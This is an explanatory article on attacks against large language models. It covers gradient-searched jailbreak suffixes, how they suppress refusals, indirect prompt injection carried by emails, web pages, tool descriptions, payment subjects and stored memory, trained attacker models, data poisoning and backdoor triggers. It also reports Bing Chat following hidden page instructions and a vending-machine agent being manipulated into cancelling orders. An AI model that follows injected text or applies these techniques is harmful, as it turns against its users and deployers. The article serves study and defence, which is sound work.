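# Adversarial examples, prompt injection and backdoors in large language models

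## How a language model takes in text, and where an attacker can reach it

Adversarial examples, prompt injection and backdoors are three kinds of attack on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each can make a model produce output that its developer and user did not want. Work on adversarial examples and poisoned training data is older than these models. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the early 2010s. Prompt injection is newer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022.

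An assistant that summarises a mailbox shows how all of them reach the model. A software firm builds the assistant on a model from a large AI laboratory. Each morning, an office worker asks it what matters in the forty messages that arrived overnight, some from colleagues and some from strangers.

### One sequence of tokens

Before the model runs, software cuts the text into tokens. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) describes these as short chunks, often only a few characters long, such as a common word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Writing a three-paragraph summary takes several hundred rounds.

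If x is the text the model starts from and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of its reply, the probability of the whole reply is

P(y₁) × P(y₂) × P(y₃) × …

where each factor is computed given x and all the earlier tokens of the reply. The opening of a reply therefore weighs heavily on the rest. One that starts as a refusal tends to continue as a refusal, and one that starts by agreeing tends to go on and help.

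The sequence has a maximum length, called the context window, and text outside the window has no effect on the output. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. Current models can take in whole books.

Several parties write the text that goes into the window. In the mailbox assistant, the sequence begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which might tell the model to be brief and to flag invoices. The user's message follows. The assistant then calls a tool that fetches the mail and adds the text of all forty messages to the sequence. A search component may also add passages from the firm's files. The model predicts its next token from the whole sequence.

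Special tokens mark where each part of the input begins and ends, and whether its role is system, user or tool. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that each model family has its own tokens, fixed by the template its developer used in training. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), system prompts are supposed to outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions.

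But a marker is just another token. A database can be built to keep commands separate from data, so that a customer's name can never run as a command. A language model has no such partition. As David C puts it, inside the model there is only ever a "next token". The model can learn to follow the ranking only through training.

Ye and colleagues measured how well training teaches a model to rely on role markers. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers, then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which marker enclosed a passage. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The classifier scored the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning when it was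 correctly marked, 83% when every marker was removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user markers. In that last case, it scored the same passages as 2% user text.

One chat about gardening is weak evidence, but the pattern held in other models. Text written in the style of a user's request still registered mainly as user text, even under a tool marker. A stranger who writes an email that sounds like the user's own requests may therefore get some of the user's authority.

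### Training, and the odds of a refusal

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. A taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes this text as raw internet data, high in quantity and low in quality. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is not yet a good assistant.

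Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, higher-quality set of examples of how an assistant should answer. Reinforcement learning usually follows. In the version NIST describes, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training uses the same methods to make the model more likely to refuse dangerous requests and to put the developer's instructions above other text.

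Each stage of training changes the same weights, which makes some outputs more likely and others less likely but does not write a rule into the model. Developers therefore report the results as rates. Anthropic found that training on a small set of chats, in which a model advises someone on an ethical dilemma, cut misbehaviour to zero on a different test, where the model used tools on its own. That result covers only the scenarios in one test, and a new scenario can still produce the behaviour.

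Chance also affects which token the software picks. The model gives every candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the software picks token i with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is a setting called temperature. When T is near zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring token. Raising T makes it more likely to pick one of the others.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how temperature and random seed affect refusals. He put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request once at every combination of four temperatures and five seeds. Another model sorted the replies into refusal, partial help and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got replies in more than one category across the 20 runs. Changing only the seed changed the category for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature zero and for 13% to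 24% at temperature one.

The stability of the answers varied by topic. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests about copyrighted text got unstable answers, while none of the 15 about self-harm did. So training can make refusals very dependable where the rule is clear. Some of the apparent flips were errors by the model that sorted the answers, and all four models tested had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the percentages should not be applied to large commercial systems. But even in those systems, a single refusal doesn't show that the model would refuse the same request again.

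An attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%. When a developer quotes an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an attack reaches its goal, a low rate per attempt may therefore be poor protection if an attacker can easily make many attempts.

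### What an agent adds

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, to carry out a task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the system receives a goal, splits it into steps, acts through a tool, takes in the result, revises its plan and repeats. A person checks in much less often than the system acts.

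The mailbox assistant becomes an agent once it can fetch mail for itself, and a more dangerous one once the firm lets it reply, forward and delete. It then combines private data, text from outsiders and the power to act. Syed and colleagues point out that a person can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent may already have done something hard to reverse. Xu and colleagues compare the agent to a deputy who uses the user's privileges. The email account sends any message the assistant submits, because the user authorised the assistant.

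Two further features make errors last. Each tool result is added to the context, so the model bases its next step partly on the results of any earlier bad step. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions, and Xu and colleagues warn that an agent can later treat corrupted text stored there as trusted context. A hostile message received on Monday might therefore still affect what the assistant does on Friday, even after the user has deleted the message.

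All of this widens the range of unaligned output, meaning text or actions from a model that go against what its developer and its user intend. "Developer" covers both the laboratory that trained the model and the firm that built the product. In *Claude's Constitution*, the 2026 document that Anthropic uses in training its model Claude, Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" for those whose instructions should carry weight: Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and the users. Other people who appear in a conversation, such as the sender of an email, have interests that the model should consider, but they are not principals.

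The definition is harder to apply when the user is the attacker. Someone who coaxes forbidden instructions out of a chatbot has received what they wanted, so the output can only be judged against the developer's intention. Unaligned output can also occur without an attacker. Askell and Carlsmith concede that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match their description of it. The attacks are ways to cause such output on purpose.

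### Three points of entry

An attacker can reach the mailbox assistant through the wording of an input, the content of a document, or the training data. NIST classifies attackers by what they control, and its categories are nearly the same: query access, resource control and training data control.

Whoever types into the assistant controls the wording of the input. This is usually the office worker, but it could be someone who has taken over the account. They might rephrase a forbidden request until the model complies. A jailbreak is any input a user gives a model that gets it to do what its safety training forbids, whatever the technique. One technique is to use a program that systematically tries many variants of an input and keeps those that make the attacker's chosen output more probable. An input altered this way so that the model gives the chosen output is called an adversarial example,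 and it may look like nothing a person would write.

A stranger cannot type into the assistant but can send an email, which the assistant will put into its context even if nobody has opened it. Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows, as an instruction, text that it should treat as data. The attack is called indirect when the text is in a web page, email, file or tool result that the model later takes in on someone else's behalf. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. An attacker can similarly send an email with a few sentences meant for the assistant instead of the mailbox's owner. The attacker needs an email address but no access to the system, and NIST observes that the person harmed is often the user.

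An attacker can reach the model through its training data, long before the office worker starts using the product. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Pretraining draws on so much of the public web that nobody can inspect it all. NIST notes that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when a trigger (a particular word, phrase or condition) is present. Without the trigger the model can behave normally, which makes the backdoor hard to find by ordinary testing. A backdoored mailbox assistant might summarise messages faithfully for a year, then leave out every security warning when it summarises a message containing a certain phrase.

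NIST also lists model control, the ability to change the weights directly. An attacker with that ability can publish a model containing a backdoor for others to build on. If the firm behind the mailbox assistant used that model, it would unknowingly install the backdoor, and further fine-tuning might not remove it.

### Three grades of evidence

Published accounts of these attacks range from experiments on a single small model to real break-ins, and are easy to confuse. A laboratory result is an attack that researchers have shown in an experiment, and a disclosed flaw is one they have shown against a real product. An attack in use is one that somebody has directed at real targets.

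MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, applies a similar scale in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) define a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if testers have made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue has since gained a filter that sorts techniques by this measure. A disclosed flaw has to meet a slightly stricter test than "demonstrated", because testing on a realistic replica of a product does not count.

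Syed and colleagues cite prompt injection examples of the lower two grades. The laboratory result comes from Zhan and colleagues, who ran 1,054 test cases of indirect injection and succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4. The disclosed flaw comes from Greshake and colleagues, who made the attack work against several applications already in service. NIST's example of an attack in use predates language models. Spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt what its spam filter learned, so that later malicious mail would get through.

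The researchers supplied an attack in every trial, so the one-in-four figure does not mean that a quarter of mailboxes are in danger. A disclosed flaw shows that a product was vulnerable on the day of the test, but the vendor may have fixed it since. An attack in use shows that someone thought it worth trying, but not necessarily that it worked.

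## Adversarial examples: inputs found by automated search

Adversarial examples first drew wide attention in image recognition. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues changed the pixels of photographs too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the originals correctly mislabelled the altered ones. The same altered picture often misled a second network too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in 2014. A picture contains many thousands of pixel values and the network adds up their effects, so tiny changes that all push towards a wrong answer can together change the output a lot.

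The attacker finds the harmful direction from the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the output would change if each input value rose slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. Computing the gradient requires having a copy of the network, and researchers call this white-box access. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs.

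In 2019 Wallace, Feng and colleagues applied the idea to text. They searched for short strings of words that would push a language model towards a chosen output when added to any text. They called these strings universal triggers, but they are not backdoor triggers, because the weakness arose during ordinary training and nobody had planted it.

Text is harder to attack this way than images, because an attacker can make a pixel one per cent brighter but has to swap whole tokens. A gradient predicts the effect of very small changes, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of a swap. Trying every combination is not feasible either, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues reported that automatic search still could not reliably break chatbots with safety training.

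### A search for the first words of a reply

Later that year, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a simple method that worked. A program chose a suffix, a short run of tokens, to add to an otherwise unchanged harmful request. The program searched for a suffix that would make the model begin its reply by agreeing to help and restating the request, rather than one that would produce a particular harmful text.

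If r is the request with everything around it, s is the suffix and y* is the chosen opening, m tokens long, the search tries to find the s that maximises

P(y* | r, s) = P(y*₁ | r, s) × P(y*₂ | r, s, y*₁) × … × P(y*ₘ | r, s, y*₁, …, y*ₘ₋₁)

This is the usual probability of a reply, except that the attacker chooses the reply's first words in advance. The method uses gradients to find candidate tokens to change in the suffix, which is why it is called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

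Aiming at the opening of the response has two advantages. The attacker doesn't have to guess which of the many ways to comply with a harmful request the model would choose. The same kind of opening also suits any request, so one suffix might work for many. Researchers call a suffix universal if it works on requests it was not made for, and transferable if it works on other models.

Zou and colleagues ran the search on Vicuna, a family of open models trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 25 harmful requests to find one suffix for each model. On requests not used in the search, the suffix succeeded 98% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 84% against Llama 2. The best earlier method succeeded 35% of the time on Llama 2.

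They also tested suffixes made on open models against the commercial chatbots of the day, using 388 requests. The table gives the share of requests each chatbot made a reasonable attempt to fulfil.

| Chatbot | Request alone | One suffix, made on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
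| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Guanaco is another family of open models. The last column counts a request as a success if any of the suffixes worked, so it partly reflects the advantage of trying repeatedly. The paper attributes the high figure for GPT-3.5 to Vicuna having been trained on ChatGPT's answers, since attacks are known to carry over well between a model and one trained to imitate it. The figure for Claude 2 may be low partly because a filter seemed to block some requests before they reached the model.

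Zou and colleagues disclosed these flaws in real products to the companies before publishing, and expected the exact strings to stop working. They doubted that anyone could remove the underlying weakness, given that ten years of work on the same problem in computer vision had not done so. They guessed that nobody had found such a simple attack earlier because previous research had mostly tried to fool text classifiers. Adding a string of nonsense to a classifier's input proves little, since it changes the text being classified, but someone jailbreaking a chatbot has no reason to care whether the suffix looks like nonsense.

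*Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B range from 23.7% to 88%, and attributes the spread mainly to chance in the search. The rate also depends on how success is measured. The 2023 paper reported 88% on the same 25 requests that its search had used, but 56% when it ran a separate search for each request.

### How far one suffix reaches

Zou and colleagues searched over many requests at once to make their suffixes universal, but this turned out to be unnecessary. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that a suffix made for a single request on a single model tends to work on others. For *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes on Google's small Gemma 2 model, each for one request, and tested each with 741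 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

Adversarial suffixes seem to exploit something that has little to do with the subject of the request. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and a new request explained at most 5% of the variation in the suffix's success on the new request. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

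But models differ greatly in how often a suffix found for one request works on others. In *AnchorRep* (2026), the best suffix for Mistral-7B also worked on 93% of 29 other requests, but fewer than 1% of attempts to reuse a suffix succeeded on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. The paper concludes that universality results from weak safety training and is not a basic property of these networks. The Vicuna result fits that conclusion poorly. Ball and colleagues chose Vicuna as an example of an easily jailbroken model, and Zou and colleagues had a 98% success rate on a Vicuna of the same size. Zou and colleagues searched for their suffix over 25 requests, which may account for some of the gap. Better safety training probably does help models resist universal suffixes, but it can't fully explain the differences between models if Vicuna also resists them.

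### Why a string of nonsense can undo a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal and let the base model continue, that share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

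Conversely, supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer to the safety-trained models raised the share of harmful replies from almost nothing to over 50%. The training process helps to explain why. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then change their minds, so the model sees no examples of recovering from a bad start. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach recovery either, because a model that consistently opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a bad start for the training to penalise. A suffix that changes the opening therefore bypasses the part of the reply where safety training has most effect.

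If this is right, training that reaches further into the reply should make models more robust, and there is some evidence that it does. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested staged training on three models. Compared with a standard method, it nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. The models also resisted attacks better when the attacker supplied the opening of the reply.

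But suffixes do more than change the opening of the model's response. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an agreeable opening themselves, adding a GCG suffix still raised the success rate above that of the opening alone. The suffix must therefore also affect the model before it produces its first word.

One candidate is an internal signal for refusal. As a model processes a token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues averaged these over harmful requests and subtracted their average over harmless ones, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Removing that direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

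Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix pushed the activations away from this refusal direction, then tried the suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 pairings per model. In all four models, a larger push was associated with more success. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2 and by about 35 in Llama 2. When the researchers rewarded a larger push during the search, success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%. The push seems to help cause the jailbreak, but deliberately strengthening it helped little on a model that was already hard to attack.

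Refusal may also depend on more than one direction. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing one direction was enough to stop refusals in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more, where refusal is spread over several directions. Three of Ball and colleagues' four models have fewer than 8 billion parameters. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how much each token of a suffix suppressed the features linked to refusal in a Gemma and a Llama model. The suffixes were made by another method because GCG had no success against either model.

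The position of the suffix also matters. It comes at the end of the user's message, right before a few special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's assessment of whether a conversation is harmful shows up far more clearly at these tokens than in the text of the reply.

Information gets from one token to a later one through attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token contributes. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to these last special tokens. Nearly all the attacks then failed, while blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the sequence had much less effect. They also copied the attention results at the special tokens from a successful attack into a failed one with the same request, and in most cases the failed attack then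 succeeded.

They also calculated how much each part of the input contributed at the last of these tokens. GCG suffixes contributed about one and a half times as much as other kinds of added text, including jailbreaks written by hand. In some layers, the suffixes contributed nearly everything and the harmful request almost nothing. Suffixes that contributed more also tended to work on more requests, with a moderate correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. The researchers also tested this link by weakening the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the special tokens. On a set of attacks chosen so that 60% succeeded, the success rate fell to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, while scores on ordinary tasks dropped by at most about two percentage points.

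These findings fit together. The suffix outweighs the request's influence at the tokens where the model would register it as harmful, which weakens the signal for refusal. The reply then opens with agreement, and the model continues from that opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues interpret their result similarly, as a more direct view of the shift away from refusal that others had measured. Almost all the evidence comes from open models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, and most of it concerns GCG, so it is still a guess that large commercial models fail in the same way.

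Some adversarial text changes a model's decision rather than overcoming a refusal. *FlipJev* (2026) attacked Jev, a model that returns a decision about a document instead of writing prose. The researchers found suffixes without access to the model's weights. On 264 documents that the search had not used, these suffixes reversed 122 answers (46%). They reversed 155 when the researchers added an instruction marking the boundary between the task and the document. That instruction should have helped if Jev was obeying the suffixes as commands. The result suggests that particular words changed the decision whether or not Jev treated them as instructions, which is closer to how an altered photograph misleads a classifier.

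### Images and sound

Many current models accept pictures as well as text. Software converts the picture into numbers that feed the same network as the words, so an attacker can change each value slightly, with the gradient as a good guide, as in the early image attacks. Zou and colleagues needed to target a whole phrase of the reply when they used text alone, but they noted that earlier attacks on models that take images often succeeded by targeting only the first token.

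*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) made altered images on one open model, InstructBLIP, and tested them on two others. An automatic classifier found some form of toxic language in about 53% of LLaVA's replies and 38% of MiniGPT-4's. Allowing larger pixel changes made almost no difference on LLaVA, where the figure was 50% with no limit. These figures are hard to interpret without the rate for unaltered images. If LLaVA often produces toxic language when given the same text and an unaltered image, the alterations may have contributed little.

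An image can also carry an attack as visible text. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker model at OpenAI that produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a false web address printed on it. An agent that reads the receipt may act on the address. This is prompt injection through an image, and it doesn't require tiny changes to pixels.

Sound is continuous too, so an attacker can slightly adjust the measurements that make up a recording. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner made changes to recordings that a listener would hardly notice, but that caused a speech-to-text system to transcribe phrases of their choosing. In 2019 Neekhara and colleagues found single disturbances that caused errors across many recordings. Both studies attacked transcription systems, so they show that the principle applies to sound but provide little evidence of how often it would work on a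 language model that takes spoken input.

### Transfer to newer models

Most potential attackers of a commercial chatbot do not have its weights, so the danger from gradient search depends largely on whether suffixes made on open models still work on closed ones, as they did in 2023.

In early 2025, Huang and colleagues designed the search to also suppress refusals, and reported attack success rates of 76% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 66% on o3-mini and 48% on o1-preview. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

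Success rates reported in 2026 are much lower. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to make adversarial text, and wrapped it around instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads. On other models, they tested only text that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. Larger Qwen models followed the hidden instructions in 22% to 36% of trials. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

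The two studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues tried to get a harmful answer and used a search designed to suppress refusals. Hofer and colleagues used the ordinary search and counted a success only if the agent carried out a specific action, such as sending an email to a given address. The newer models may well be more robust, but they can't be credited with the whole difference in success rates.

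Other work suggests that transfer is fragile. *Snare* (2026) lightly fine-tuned open models using a method that adds a small set of new weights, and suffixes made on the originals then failed completely on the fine-tuned versions. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, transferred to Qwen 2.5 better than suffixes made on Qwen 2.5 transferred to Llama 3.2. If this holds more generally, few suffixes made on an easily attacked open model will work on a well-defended commercial one.

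### Search programs, human writers and models that write attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that gradient attacks on language models are slow, computationally intensive and unreliable, and that expert human writers routinely do better through trial and error. As part of a wider test of defences, they held a contest with more than 500 participants. In one comparison, the participants succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none. Zou and colleagues had expected the opposite, that automated attacks would be much faster and more effective than handwritten ones, as they proved to be for image classifiers.

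The gradient may not contribute much. Hofer and colleagues ran a version of GCG on some of their tasks that picked replacement tokens at random instead of using gradients, and kept those that helped. This version succeeded in about 33% of trials, compared with 25% for the original. The benefit therefore seems to come from trying many variants and keeping the best, which an attacker can do without access to the weights if they have some way to score each attempt.

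This has made another kind of search more important, in which one language model writes an attack in ordinary prose, a second scores the target's response, and the first revises its attempt. The results still count as adversarial examples because a systematic search produced them, but they are readable and work because of their meaning. Against Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues had a 45% success rate with this approach and 24% with GCG. Against GPT-5, the approach succeeded in less than 5% of attempts, but over repeated attempts it succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks.

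The success of the attacks depends heavily on the skill of the model that writes them. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini instead of the larger GPT-5 to write attacks meant to work across many tasks, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Writing such attacks seems to need a more capable model than writing attacks for a single task. If so, this kind of search should get stronger as models improve, even without new methods.

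*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of the leading models of 2026, all from Anthropic, on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. Search by an attacker model succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% with Fable 5 and 8.8% with the later Fable 5.1. Most successes came within the first one or two revisions. Fixed templates, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on the two models tested with them. The study did not test GCG suffixes.

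Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, mainly because persuasive wording worked on it more often. When the attacker model rephrased each request once, using human persuasion techniques and without seeing any response, 7.6% of requests succeeded on Fable 5.1 and 0.4% on Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may have widened the gap. Even so, a single persuasive message worked almost as well as a full search, which is a reason not to assume that each release will be more robust than the last.

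Wallace and colleagues trained a model, OpenAI's GPT-Red, to attack other models with prompt injections. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding GPT-Red whenever an injection worked. The models it attacked were trained at the same time and rewarded for resisting the injections and finishing their original task. The researchers then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 contest in which people had written injections. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human writers succeeded in 13%.

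That reverses the finding of Nasr and colleagues, at least for this task. Not all of the gain came from the special training. With one attempt and no access to the target, the general-purpose GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human writers, and it did considerably better once it could test and revise its attacks. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. The contest did not test how well each side could find scenarios, because it supplied them and each side only had to write the attacks.

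GPT-Red also worked outside simulations. Its makers let it practise on a simulated version of an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, then tested it against the real agent. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

A trained attacker model also avoids much of the transfer problem because it can write new attacks. Individual attacks from an early version of GPT-Red often failed on models other than the one they were written for, much as suffixes do. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacker model against one commercial target and then used it, without further training, on six others. It transferred well, including to GPT-6-Luna. A developer can block a known suffix, but a trained attacker model can write another attack.

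## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what the model reads

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3. In the first, the prompt asked the model to translate English text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore those directions and give a joke phrase as the translation, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and that it must carry on translating, but GPT-3 produced the joke phrase again.

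The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection". Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that it was a real security flaw, because companies were already building products in the same way. A developer wrote an instruction, such as a request to translate, and the software added the customer's text to the end.

The mailbox assistant does this on a larger scale, with forty emails added to the instructions. Suppose one email contains a request to leave the bank's security warning out of the summary. The role marker shows that the request came from a tool, but training has also made the model likely to comply with text that looks like a request. If the wording influences the model more than the marker does, the model omits the warning, and nothing outside the model checks whose request it followed.

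Ye and colleagues tested whether this kind of confusion predicts when an attack will work. They asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained a hidden request to send out a private file. The request was always the same, but they varied the text around it using 212 templates. Their classifier scored how strongly the model internally represented the request as the user's own words. In 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when the score was lowest and 70% when it was highest. Stating that the user had written the request raised the score. Templates that stated this made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5%.

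This correlation can't prove that the confusion causes the compliance, since some wordings may be more persuasive for other reasons. But even among the templates that all named the user as the source, higher scores went with higher success rates, so the score seems to measure more than the choice of template.

### Who attacks whom

In direct prompt injection, the attacker sends the text to the application directly, and the victim is usually the business that runs it. Willison describes a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. People soon got the bot to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

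Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap, but each can occur without the other. Someone who makes a translation service tell jokes has injected a prompt without breaking any safety rule. Persuading a chatbot to give a forbidden answer is jailbreaking, even if the whole message is openly a user's request.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker never uses the application and the victim is often a user who asked an innocent question. For example, a website can add instructions to a passage that a visitor copies and pastes into a chatbot. The instructions are then part of the user's own message, but the user didn't write them and is still the victim.

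The researchers' main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let it read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions, hidden from visitors, in their own test pages, and Bing Chat followed them. Depending on the instructions, it pressed the user for their real name, promoted a fake gift card, gave false summaries or slanted its answers politically. It usually kept doing so for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a page.

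The attackers could leave the details of the deception to the model. One injection only instructed Bing Chat to persuade the user without raising suspicion. When a user said they were a journalist, the model asked whether they wrote under their real name.

The attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, was weaker. Instructions in the comments of a software package could affect Copilot's suggestions, but success depended heavily on the surrounding code and dropped sharply in larger programs. The other demonstrations used mock applications with prepared emails and web pages. In one, the model forwarded the injection to the user's contacts, and in another, it fetched new instructions from a simulated attacker's server.

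These were individual demonstrations, and Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates. The demonstrations showed that Bing Chat had the flaw in early 2023, but not how often an attack would have worked on an ordinary user.

### What can carry an injection

Any text that an outsider can write and a model will read can carry an injection. An injection on a web page works only if a model reads the page, though Greshake and colleagues point out that attackers can use the usual tricks to raise a page in search results. Attackers can also email an injection directly to a chosen person. An injection in a shared document or code package reaches everyone who opens it with an assistant running.

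An attacker can also succeed with much less access, such as the ability to post a hotel review, an example given in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). A stranger can get text to a banking assistant by sending its user a small payment. In a banking test in *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the injection is in the subject line of a small transfer to the victim's account, and the assistant reads it when it looks up recent payments.

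Instructions could also be hidden in a tool's description. An agent needs information about what each of its tools does, and in the mock applications of Greshake and colleagues, descriptions in the opening prompt provided it. An outside supplier who writes a tool's description can include instructions in it. The model may then read them at the start of every task, even if it never uses the tool.

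Images can also carry written instructions, as with the false web address on OpenAI's coffee-shop receipt. Greshake and colleagues describe a short injection that gets the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so anyone inspecting the first document has less to notice.

### How memory makes one exposure last

An assistant's memory can carry an injection from one conversation into later ones. Greshake and colleagues gave a mock GPT-4 assistant a simple way to store notes, and an injection made it save part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation. It then read the note and began following the injection again.

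In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) describe an email that falsely says a user prefers to send copies of invoices to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might store the preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

The attack works only if the system saves the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each step on six models that were current in spring 2026. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, using one reusable template that an automated search had found.

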